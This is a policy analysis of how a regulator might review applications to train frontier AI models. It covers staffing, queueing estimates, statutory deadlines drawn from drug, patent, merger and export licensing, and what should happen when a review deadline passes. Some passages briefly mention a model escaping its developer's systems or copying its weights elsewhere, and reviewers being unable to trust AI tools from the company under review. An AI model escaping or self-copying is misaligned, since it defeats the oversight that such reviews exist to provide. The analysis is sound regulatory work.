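If reviewing a training application took as many staff hours as reviewing a new drug takes the FDA (7,849), a team would need about 33 people to finish in six weeks, and four teams would need about 130. If it took the roughly 15,000 hours implied by the NRC's figures for a reactor's environmental review, four teams would need about 250 people to finish in the same time. These are only rough guides, since nobody has measured the work for AI.

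Money may be easier to find than people. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. At those prices, 20 moderate audits would cost at least $20 million, or about a fifth of that annual budget.

Khan argues that tests need comparatively little computing power, because running a finished model takes much less than training one. In her view, the harder constraints are expert staff, whom AI companies can pay much more, and classified computing facilities. CAISI would also need those experts for other proposed duties, such as setting standards, certifying private assessors and measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development. Special hiring powers would let it recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay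 gap.

Most people with the right experience have worked for a company that would be applying. The 2024 model bill would bar from the agency's senior posts anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. That protects the agency's independence but rules out many of the people who best understand current training methods. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise where people who recently worked at a developer do narrow technical tasks and someone else leads the review.

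The model bill's randomly chosen panels involve a similar trade-off. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to win over its judges, but it could slow reviews, since the NRC saved much of its time by keeping one team on a company's successive designs. A regulator could keep the same technical staff on each developer and choose only the judges at random.

Secure computing could also become a bottleneck. Tests for biological and cyber dangers may draw on classified information, and Khan says the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form. If CAISI had one secure facility and each application needed it for an average of two weeks, then under the same queueing model applications would wait an average of 6.7 weeks for the facility, regardless of the number of review teams. If each application needed it for an average of one week, the average wait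 would be about four days.

The UK AI Security Institute could do some of the work for an international board, such as testing a developer's previous model while CAISI inspected its security. But it can currently test only the models developers agree to share. It would also need to see CAISI's results to avoid repeating the work. In June, US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

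Private evaluators could add capacity, but Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of them doesn't yet exist. Khan doubts that governments need to build one for this purpose. She argues that because there are about five frontier developers, government assessment could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

### Could AI tools shorten the review?

AI tools could help most where there is too much material for people to read. Scher and colleagues propose requiring developers to submit all their training data, which covers nearly the whole internet and is more than any human team could read. An AI system could search the data for dangerous biological information and compare the training code with a list of approved methods. Reviewers would then look at what it flagged. AI tools could also check applications for missing documents, rerun existing tests and sort through transcripts.

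Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can. They also suggest letting an AI system analyse or summarise information too sensitive for a company to show outsiders. They expect automation to lower the cost of audits over time, but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

If such tools halved the time for the completeness check, the technical checks and the reading of the safety argument, the review would fall from 13 weeks to 9 in the middle case for a known developer. The effect on the queue would be larger, because each application would take a team three weeks instead of six. With three teams, the average wait in the queue would fall from 5.2 weeks to 0.2, and the developer's total wait from about 18 weeks to about 9.

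Even if the tools did all of that work instantly, the developer's answers and the board's decision would still take five weeks. Inspectors would also have to visit sites and interview staff, and some questions would need new experiments. Faster analysis wouldn't shorten those experiments or get governments to agree.

The evidence that AI can already do half of this work is mixed. Unreliable AI agents hampered the inspection at OpenAI, and METR had no success with evaluations that models designed. Current tools seem better suited to searching and repeating known tests than to deciding what to test or whether a new safety argument holds.

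The best AI tools for the review would probably also come from the companies under review. A regulator could protect the applicant's trade secrets by running a rival's model on its own secure computers, but it would still need to know whether it could trust the model's output. Part of the review is checking whether the developer's existing models are trustworthy, so reviewers couldn't assume that the model they were using was.

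## What happens to the quality of review when a deadline is set?

A legislature could set a three-month limit on review by statute. Two US Senate bills and an executive order have proposed time limits for AI, from 21 to 90 days, but all of them concern the release of finished models. Nobody has tested any of these limits for long, so the best evidence on how deadlines affect review comes from drugs and patents. It suggests that reviewers with too little time approve things they would otherwise have questioned.

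### Time limits proposed for AI

The longest of these limits is the 90 days in S.5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results with a written notice. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.

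The office could prohibit the release if it found that the developer hadn't done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It then had five days to tell the developer. The developer could ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, and appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had another 90 days. A developer that did both could wait 280 days, plus the time it spent preparing its requests.

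The 90 days would probably not have included a full round of outside testing, because the office's main task was to assess the developer's own results. The bill would also have required developers to follow safety standards during training, but they wouldn't have needed permission to start a run.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system instead. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the system covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days, reportedly cut from 90. The model would next go to selected "trusted partners", so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

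According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market, but wouldn't require them to get the NSA's approval or fix the problems it found. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the NSA would receive the model's weights, and that a developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

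| Proposal | Time limit | How it counts the time | Can the reviewer block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (2024) | At most 90 days | Forward from acceptance of the developer's notice | Yes |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Up to 30 days | Back from a wider release | No |
| S.5061 (2026) | At least 21 days | Back from the launch | No |

When the review period is counted back from a launch date, the developer knows exactly when the wait will end, but the evaluators get only the days the schedule leaves them. Twenty-one calendar days contain 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that are considered appropriate for most tests under the EU's code. A developer might also discover late that the rule applied. Draft text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model partly by its performance at dangerous tasks, which the developer may not know until it has tested the finished model.

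### The bills of late 2026

Three more recent bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Its regulator could therefore block a model by not approving it, so the length of the review would matter more than it does under the June order.

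The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, relies more on safety rules and emergency powers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement mentions no review period. Such a power has no natural starting date for a review clock, since the government could use it whenever it learned of a danger.

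The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would limit how long the government can stop a developer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it.

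Only this time limit could directly affect a training run, because the power covers development as well as release. The developer would still not need a licence to start training. The Secretary would have 45 days to make a provisional order final, about half the three months that an ordinary review of a training plan might take. But investigators would have a partly trained model to examine, and would be looking into a particular danger instead of the whole plan.

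None of the release limits would transfer easily to a training licence. By the earlier estimate, a regulator would need about 11 weeks, or 77 days, to review a known developer's application after the completeness check. A 90-day limit that started on acceptance would leave about 13 days to spare. A new developer's application would take about 16 weeks, or 112 days, and would exceed that limit by about three weeks even if nothing went wrong. A 30-day limit would be too short for even the quickest review of a known developer, which would take about 35 days.

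### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known evidence that deadlines can harm a review comes from the FDA. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the timing of new drug approvals from 1950 to 2005. They found that after a 1992 law introduced deadlines, approvals bunched in the last weeks before a decision was due.

They then looked at drugs that companies had submitted since January 1993, when the deadlines began. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and counted how many in each group later ran into trouble:

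| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn, so a handful of cases can change the result.

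That made errors in the data especially important. FDA officials responded in the same journal that some of the researchers' data were wrong, and that the association was no longer statistically significant after correction. The researchers accepted that there were errors but maintained that the pattern remained after correcting them. The figures in the table come from the original analysis, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

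Carpenter and his colleagues found the same pattern in their 2012 study of deadlines. They also examined records from the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts it consults on difficult drugs. The records suggested that deadlines might interfere with deliberation late in a review and with how the agency communicates a drug's risks.

Some of the difference probably comes from the drugs themselves. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, while a drug with a doubtful safety record is more likely to remain undecided as the deadline approaches. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been at least as doubtful.

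Overall, safety withdrawals rose only slightly after the 1992 law took effect. GAO's 2002 audit found that 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before it were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after. With roughly two hundred approvals in each period, the difference is about one drug. The law also paid for many more reviewers, who may have improved the average review even if the last-minute ones got worse. The FDA's experience is therefore stronger evidence against rushing the end of a review than against setting a deadline.

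The last steps of a training review, reading the safety argument and making a decision, would be the hardest to rush safely because the safety argument relies on the earlier technical checks. Suppose the deadline is 90 days, those checks take six weeks instead of the expected three, and the developer needs five weeks instead of three to answer questions. Only 13 days would remain for the last steps, which should take about 35.

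A regulator could reduce this risk by setting earlier deadlines for each part of the review, as the NRC did for the chapters of NuScale's application. Managers would then find out in the third week that the security inspection was late, early enough to send more people. This wouldn't help if the delay came from an experiment that couldn't be sped up.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent review offers a cleaner test, because the time allowed changes while the reviewer stays the same. The US Patent and Trademark Office allots its examiners about 19 hours per application on average. When it promotes an examiner, it cuts that allowance, typically by 10 to 15%, on the theory that senior examiners work faster.

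*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through a series of promotions that cut the time they were allowed for each application. As the allowance fell, each examiner scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

Examiners also gain experience as they rise, which may make them more generous. The researchers could partly separate this effect from the effect of having less time, because experience builds up gradually while the time allowance drops on the day of the promotion. The comparison also avoids the main problem with the drug study, since it doesn't depend on which applications happened to reach a deadline.

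Whether a rushed examiner wrongly grants patents or wrongly refuses them depends partly on the law. An inventor is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it, and refusing takes time because the examiner must search through earlier inventions and write up an argument. An examiner who runs out of time therefore tends to grant the patent. If inventors had to prove that their ideas were new, a rushed examiner might refuse more patents.

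S.5616 would have put AI reviewers in a similar position to patent examiners. The office could prohibit a release only if it determined that the model posed risks that had not been sufficiently mitigated, so a reviewer who needed another month to establish a danger would have had no grounds to block the release. Under a training licence that required the developer to show its plan was safe, an unfinished review would be a reason to refuse the licence.

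But changing the burden of proof would not remove the pressure to approve. A drug company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, yet the agency's approvals still bunched before the deadline. Reviewers can send the company a letter listing the remaining problems, but they then have to justify the delay to the company, to patients and perhaps to Congress. An AI regulator would face the same pressure from a developer with thousands of idle chips.

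Mistakes also do less harm at the patent office. Most patents never matter commercially, and a court can cancel a bad one if somebody challenges it, so a quick first look is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of thousands of applications a year. With 20 training applications a year, any of which could lead to a model being stolen or escaping the developer's systems, there is much less reason to limit the hours spent on each.

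### How an agency makes room for a deadline

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) analyses how agencies respond when legislators set a deadline for a task. Without new staff, an agency can move people from work that has no deadline, put less effort into the task, or use a quicker procedure, such as issuing a new regulation without first asking the public to comment.

Much of their evidence concerns writing regulations, which takes years and affects whole industries, so we can't use its numbers to estimate how fast an agency would process an application. But moving staff causes problems in licensing too, as when the NRC fell behind on X-energy's technical reports. Delays like that don't appear in a table of licensing times, even when they slow the next application.

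The most important work an AI regulator would do without a deadline is probably its yearly inspections of developers' security and its tests on existing models. They allow the review of a known developer to take about 13 weeks instead of 18. If the regulator kept postponing them to meet its deadlines, it would have to do them during the next application or skip them. A statute could set dates for the inspections too, but a regulator with a deadline for everything would have no spare staff when a difficult application arrived.

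### Meeting a deadline on paper

An agency can also change what counts as a review. It can refuse to accept an application, so the clock never starts. It can stop the clock while it waits for answers from the applicant. Or it can reject the application just before time runs out and invite the applicant to try again, with a new deadline.

All three have legitimate uses. Reviewers shouldn't spend weeks on an application that lacks its security plan, and they can't control how quickly a developer answers. A rejection with clear reasons may be better than a hasty approval. But a regulator behind schedule has an incentive to find something missing, ask one more question, or reject a plan it hasn't finished reading.

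The next table shows how these delays could add up for a developer applying for a training licence under a 90-day limit. The durations are invented.

| Step | Days | Does the 90-day clock run? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check, after which the regulator returns the file | 14 | No |
| Developer adds the missing material | 10 | No |
| Second completeness check | 14 | No |
| First review | 85 | Yes |
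| Pauses while the developer answers questions | 30 | No |
| Developer revises its plan after a rejection | 20 | No |
| Second review | 85 | Yes, from zero |
| **Total** | **258** | |

The regulator has completed two reviews in 85 days each and can report that it met every deadline, but the developer has waited more than eight months. At METR's current doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about fivefold in that period.

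S.5616 allowed some of this. Its clock started only when the office accepted the developer's notice, and the bill set no time limit for accepting one. The office could also demand any other material it considered necessary. The bill didn't stop the clock while the developer gathered that material, so an office that expected trouble would have had good reason to ask for everything before accepting the notice.

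Legislators could close these gaps by starting the clock when the application arrives and limiting the number of pauses. President Trump's 2025 order on reactors similarly limits pauses. But a regulator that cannot get more time must decide on the evidence it has, and the drug and patent studies suggest that it would approve some plans it should have questioned. A safer rule would let the regulator extend the deadline once, for a stated technical reason, and require it to publish the total time since the first application.

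The regulator would need to publish more than the average review time for approved applications, because it could keep that average short by rejecting every difficult application on day 85. This would be much harder to hide if it also reported how many applications it returned at the completeness check, how many days each clock stop lasted and how many developers had to reapply.

### The backlog in export licences

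Leaving a regulator without an effective deadline is also risky. The Commerce Department, which would house the new regulator under all three bills from late 2026, already has a serious backlog of export license applications. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether companies may export sensitive goods, including advanced chips.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed companies about their export licences in 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 58% of respondents reported average review times of more than 180 days, 31% reported waits of more than 300 days, and 78% said processing times had increased significantly in the previous year. Companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and the figures are their own estimates rather than BIS records, but these limitations alone are unlikely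 to explain such long waits.

Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require BIS to decide within 90 days. Meeks argues that companies need predictable licensing to fulfil their contracts, and that the backlog undermines American leadership in chips and AI. The bill would also require reports to Congress and direct the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to audit the review process.

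This is a good argument for giving an AI regulator a deadline too. A developer can plan around a known wait by applying before its chips are free or scheduling smaller experiments, but not around a wait that might last two months or ten. Delay can also have the same effect as a refusal without anyone having to defend the decision. Under S.5616, a developer whose model the office prohibited would have received an explanation and a right of appeal, but a developer still waiting for an answer would have had neither.

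A deadline also gives the regulator a stronger case for more money. If the regulator misses the deadline on a third of applications, Congress can see that it needs more staff or a simpler process. Without a deadline, the regulator can let its queue grow for years, and the companies that suffer most may be reluctant to complain about an official who will decide their next application.

But BIS already had a 90-day limit. President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981 requires the government to resolve an export application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days of registering it. The limit excludes some periods, such as the time officials spend checking on a foreign buyer. If most companies in the survey are waiting more than 180 days, either these exclusions take up much of that time or the government is ignoring the limit. Putting the 90-day limit in a statute would give Congress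 more leverage, and the audit might show where the time goes, but setting the limit wouldn't by itself add reviewers.

Staffing also determines how much of a deadline is left for the review itself. Suppose a 90-day deadline runs from the day the regulator accepts an application and includes the time spent waiting for a free team. In the earlier queueing example, with 20 applications a year and three review teams, the average wait was 5.2 weeks. That leaves about 7.7 of the 12.9 weeks for work that should take 11, so reviewers would have to rush or skip some of it. With four teams, the average wait falls to 0.9 weeks, which leaves about 12 weeks, enough for an ordinary review.

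Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for testing finished models, under which CAISI couldn't block a release and the developer could go ahead once the time limit had passed. She points out that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. A legislature that set a short deadline and a small budget could therefore make review compulsory and still get very little of it.

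## What should happen when the deadline passes without a decision?

A law that gives a regulator 90 days to decide also needs to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Under deemed approval, the application then counts as approved. Under deemed refusal, it counts as refused, and the applicant can usually appeal. In England, for example, someone who applies to build a house and hears nothing from the council for eight weeks can appeal to a national inspectorate as if the council had refused. Many laws specify neither outcome, so the applicant keeps waiting.

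In France, silence from a public authority used to mean refusal in most cases. A 2013 law made it mean acceptance after two months, with exceptions where automatic acceptance would threaten national security or public order. The dangers that a training licence is meant to prevent would probably fall within those exceptions.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in the United States. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect 60 days after filing unless the FDA acted. The agency could postpone that date, but only to 180 days after filing.

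Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, got the application. In an FDA oral history, she recalls that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case for a newcomer. The agency had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time, because doctors could earn far more elsewhere. If everyone at the agency forgot the deadline, the company could start selling the drug, and Kelsey understood that this had happened once. Reviewers therefore got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day to make sure they had sent a letter if they had any concerns.

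Reviewers could state in the letter that the application was incomplete. The company then had to resubmit it with more evidence, which started a new 60-day period. Reviewers had to give specific reasons, but a gap in the chemistry, animal tests or human trials was enough.

Kelsey and two colleagues found the thalidomide application "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked how well the drug was absorbed, since animals might have survived large doses only because little of it entered their bodies. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more problems.

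Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked long use of thalidomide to painful nerve damage in the arms and feet. She reasoned that if the drug could do this to an adult within months, it might also harm a fetus, and the FDA asked what was known about its use in pregnancy. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label but wouldn't do another study.

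Merrell had hoped to start selling thalidomide in time for Christmas 1960, when sedatives sold well, and now risked missing Christmas 1961 too. Its representatives called Kelsey up to three times a week and complained to her superiors, according to Warsh (2018). In November 1961, Merrell told her that thalidomide was being withdrawn from the German market because it caused birth defects. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that by then companies had sold the drug in 46 countries and it had injured more than 10,000 babies.

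Kelsey held thalidomide back because the evidence of its safety was poor, before she knew that it caused birth defects. Her letters kept the drug off the market for the year in which better evidence arrived. If the FDA had done nothing, sales could have begun in November 1960.

But the 60-day rule nearly failed. It worked because a reviewer kept finding specific faults, and Kelsey suspected the application was so weak partly because Merrell had expected easy approval. A more careful application might have got through, even if Merrell had known no more about the drug's effects in pregnancy. Kelsey describes withdrawing an approved application as "quite a tedious procedure", so correcting the mistake afterwards would have been slow.

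The law also did little to control drugs before they went on sale. Merrell gave thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug and told some of them not to bother much with records. Some American babies were harmed. Kelsey and her colleagues learned how widely Merrell had distributed it only after its withdrawal. A release review for AI would leave a similar gap if a developer could train a model and use it internally without permission.

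*Orphans in the Market* recounts how Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten control of the drug industry and lower prices had too little support in the Senate until the thalidomide disaster. Congress then dropped most of the price measures and passed a revised version in October 1962. The FDA now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency missed that deadline.

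The 1962 law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, so the change in the default was only one reason reviews later took more than two years. The FDA still treats silence as approval at one earlier step, since a company can begin a first human trial if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days.

### Mergers, phone masts and chemicals

Other regulators have a variety of rules for a missed deadline:

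| Application | Time limit | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|
| US merger | 30 days, or longer if the agency demands more documents | The companies may merge, but the government can still sue |
| EU merger | 25 working days, then 90 more for an in-depth inquiry, with some extensions | Deemed approval |
| Small change to a US phone mast | 60 days | Deemed approval, once the company gives notice |
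| New US phone mast | 150 days | The company can sue |
| New US chemical, before June 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Production may begin |
| New US chemical, since June 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Production must wait, and the agency refunds its fee |

Companies planning a large merger in the United States notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait. If neither agency goes to court, the merger can proceed, but the companies don't receive an approval that protects them from a later lawsuit. The commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in 2025. Even where the law lets a regulator act late, it is hard to undo what the regulator allowed eight years earlier.

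In the EU, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline. The Commission seldom lets this happen. It can suspend the deadline when companies withhold information, and companies usually spend months in talks with officials before they formally apply.

Letting mergers proceed if the regulator doesn't object by the deadline is sensible because there are so many of them and most are harmless. The American agencies demand more documents for only about 2% of the deals reported to them. But a regulator that received 20 applications a year to train frontier models could safely leave few of them unread.

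A regulator may have good reason to avoid deciding. A local council considering a phone mast, for example, may face angry residents if it approves the mast and a lawsuit if it refuses. In 1996, Congress told councils to decide within a reasonable time. The Federal Communications Commission later interpreted this as 150 days for a new mast, but declined to make approval automatic after that. Instead, the company has to sue, and the council must then justify the delay.

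Small changes to existing masts are approved automatically after 60 days, but a 2012 law already required councils to approve those changes, so the company only gets what it was entitled to. Nobody would have a similar entitlement to train a frontier model unless Congress created one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of AI regulation, advises regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Automatic approval would start that entitlement the day after the deadline, even if nobody had examined the plan.

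The chemicals law is an especially useful example because Congress changed what happens when the regulator doesn't act in time. Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it started to make a new chemical, and could go ahead if the EPA did nothing. The act didn't require the company to test the chemical first, and GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. By then, the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had notified it about. Some of the others were surely harmless, but the agency had little evidence either way for many of them.

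Since a 2016 amendment, the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must issue an order restricting the chemical. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee and still make a decision.

The amendment took effect on the day President Obama signed it, which left the EPA no time to hire. By early 2017, more than 600 new chemicals were awaiting a decision. That August, the agency announced it had cleared the backlog, but the delays continued. In 2023, GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days, partly because it had planned its workforce poorly.

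The amendment also made each review broader, so the new default wasn't the only cause. But the EPA could no longer settle a case by doing nothing, so work it could once have skipped now joined a queue. The refund gave it little reason to hurry, because most companies paid only $16,000 under the fees set in 2018. Many also agreed to suspend the review clock when the agency needed longer, because it might otherwise have issued a restrictive order.

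### OpenAI's proposal for a missed deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, though CAISI could only recommend safeguards. The blueprint would let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". This is close to deemed approval, although CAISI would not formally approve releases.

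Two other parts of OpenAI's blueprint soften the rule. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that hadn't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer whose evaluation was late could therefore sell its model to the public but might lose government customers, at least until CAISI or another recognised evaluator finished. That gives the developer some reason to cooperate after the deadline, though public sales would matter much more to most developers.

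Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the blueprint's requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". She accepts that publishing the findings and holding developers liable for severe harm would be enough for most risks, but argues that a lawsuit would come too late for a catastrophe. She suggests guaranteeing CAISI enough money to keep up, or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline.

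The earlier queueing example can show how much this matters if a training licence used the same default. Suppose the regulator has 90 days from acceptance, an ordinary review takes 11 weeks and the staff refuse to rush. The regulator will miss the deadline whenever an application waits more than about 1.9 weeks for a free team. Under the same queueing model, the chance of waiting longer than t weeks is

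P × e^(−mt)

where P is the chance that every team is busy and m is the number of additional applications a week that the teams could handle.

| Applications a year | Teams | Unfinished after 90 days | Unfinished after a 30-day extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 48% | 29% |
| 20 | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 24 | 3 | 80% | 68% |
| 24 | 4 | 28% | 12% |

With three teams, four more applications a year would raise the share of runs that start without a finished review from about half to four-fifths. In practice, staff would probably rush to finish more reviews on time, and fewer reviews would be good. The extension helps a regulator that is occasionally late much more than one that is understaffed all year.

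Unfinished reviews would also include a disproportionate share of dangerous plans, so deemed approval would let through applications that reviewers were still worried about. Suppose 2 of the 20 applications are dangerous, and the regulator misses the deadline on half of those but on only a tenth of the other 18, because the dangerous plans raise harder questions. It will then miss an average of 2.8 deadlines a year, and one of those 2.8 applications, or 36%, will be dangerous, compared with 10% of all applications. These numbers are invented, but the effect will appear whenever dangerous plans take longer to review.

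In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz is less worried about evaluations with a time limit and no power to block. He argues that if the results were alarming enough, the government would intervene with or without specific authority, and the major developers would cooperate. That is plausible, given that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But if CAISI hasn't run the important tests by the deadline, officials may have no findings to act on.

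### The case against waiting indefinitely

The best argument for deemed approval is that an agency with no effective deadline can block a project without ever refusing it, whether because it is short of staff or because its leaders dislike a particular company. An American court can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but judges give agencies a lot of leeway, and the case could last longer than a release cycle.

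This worry became more concrete in June 2026. The government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models. It allowed Mythos 5 back on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Another developer could learn very little from that phrase about how much progress it would need to make, or by when. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

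*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the hold on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious interest in shorter waits, but the complaint about having no published standard or end date would apply equally to a regulator that wanted to favour one developer over another.

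The same problem could arise under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing. A missed deadline might therefore be a private tester's fault, and it would be unfair to make the developer suffer for it or the public bear the risk of an untested model. Congress would need to decide in advance who could replace a late tester.

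These are good reasons to give developers a remedy for an endless wait, but the remedy doesn't have to be automatic approval. For example, if a council ignores a company's application for a new phone mast, the company can go to court, but it doesn't automatically get the right to build.

### Which default suits a training licence?

The choice depends heavily on whether somebody can correct a mistake. Ignoring any benefit to the regulator from learning more, approval after a missed deadline is the better default only if

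p × H < D

where p is the chance that finishing the review would prevent a disaster, H is the damage the disaster would do and D is the cost of the additional wait. If another month costs $300 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion, p has to be below 0.3%. When a regulator can step in later and limit the damage, H is smaller and approval looks better. When it can't, even a small chance of disaster outweighs a costly wait. Among applications that have already missed the deadline, that chance is higher than usual.

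**Approval** would suit a release review better than a training licence, at least for a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. If CAISI found a serious danger two weeks after release, the developer could withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, though some harm might already have happened. Nobody could withdraw a model whose weights were free to download. A training run is somewhere in between, since the developer can stop it at any time but can't recover weights that someone has stolen or that the model has copied elsewhere.

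**Automatic refusal** prevents a run from starting unexamined and gives the developer a decision to challenge. But on its own, it lets an official avoid blame for a bad approval by letting the deadline pass, and the developer learns nothing about how to improve its plan. The regulator should therefore at least have to publish what it had and hadn't finished reviewing.

One limited extension would deal with most good-faith delays if the regulator had enough staff. In the example with 20 applications and four teams, another 30 days cut the share of unfinished reviews from 15% to 5%. But the law still has to specify what happens when the extension ends. The 1938 drug law also allowed an extension, and thalidomide could have gone on sale at the end of it if Kelsey hadn't been able to restart the review period.

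**Referral to a higher body**, such as a board outside the agency or a cabinet secretary, gives the decision to someone who can't use a backlog as an excuse for delay. American export rules already work this way on paper, with disputes going as far as the president. The higher body would usually know less about the technology, and politicians might approve a run to please a company or block it to punish one. In an international regime where governments decide by consensus, referral could also deadlock. The referral needs its own short deadline and a final default if that deadline also passes.

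The last option is **provisional approval** up to a set amount of computation, so that the developer's chips don't sit idle while the regulator finishes. The limit could be the computation used for the developer's last reviewed model, reduced to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, six months of progress makes each operation about 1.7 times as effective. A developer whose last model took 10^27 operations could then use about 6 × 10^26 before it had to stop. A new run of 4 × 10^27 operations, spread evenly over seven months, would reach that limit after about a month, enough to cover a 30-day extension.

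Provisional approval up to a computation limit would reduce the cost of delay without letting the developer train much beyond a level that somebody had already examined. The limit would fail for a new training method that produced dangerous abilities with little computation, much as o1-mini's training produced strong coding skills, so provisional approval should cover only pretraining with established methods. It should also apply only at a data centre whose security the regulator has already checked. The run would have to stop automatically at the limit, because the regulator would be under more pressure to let it continue once the developer had spent a month and millions of dollars on it.

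For harms that cannot be undone, the final default should be refusal, but the regulator shouldn't refuse an application just by waiting. A statute could allow 90 days from acceptance, one 30-day extension for a published technical reason, and then 14 days for a higher body to decide. A developer using established methods could train up to the provisional limit from day 90. If the higher body also missed its deadline, the application would fail, the run would stop, and the developer could go straight to court with the regulator's unfinished findings. The process would take at most 134 days from acceptance, during which frontier time horizons would grow about 2.3-fold at METR's current rate.

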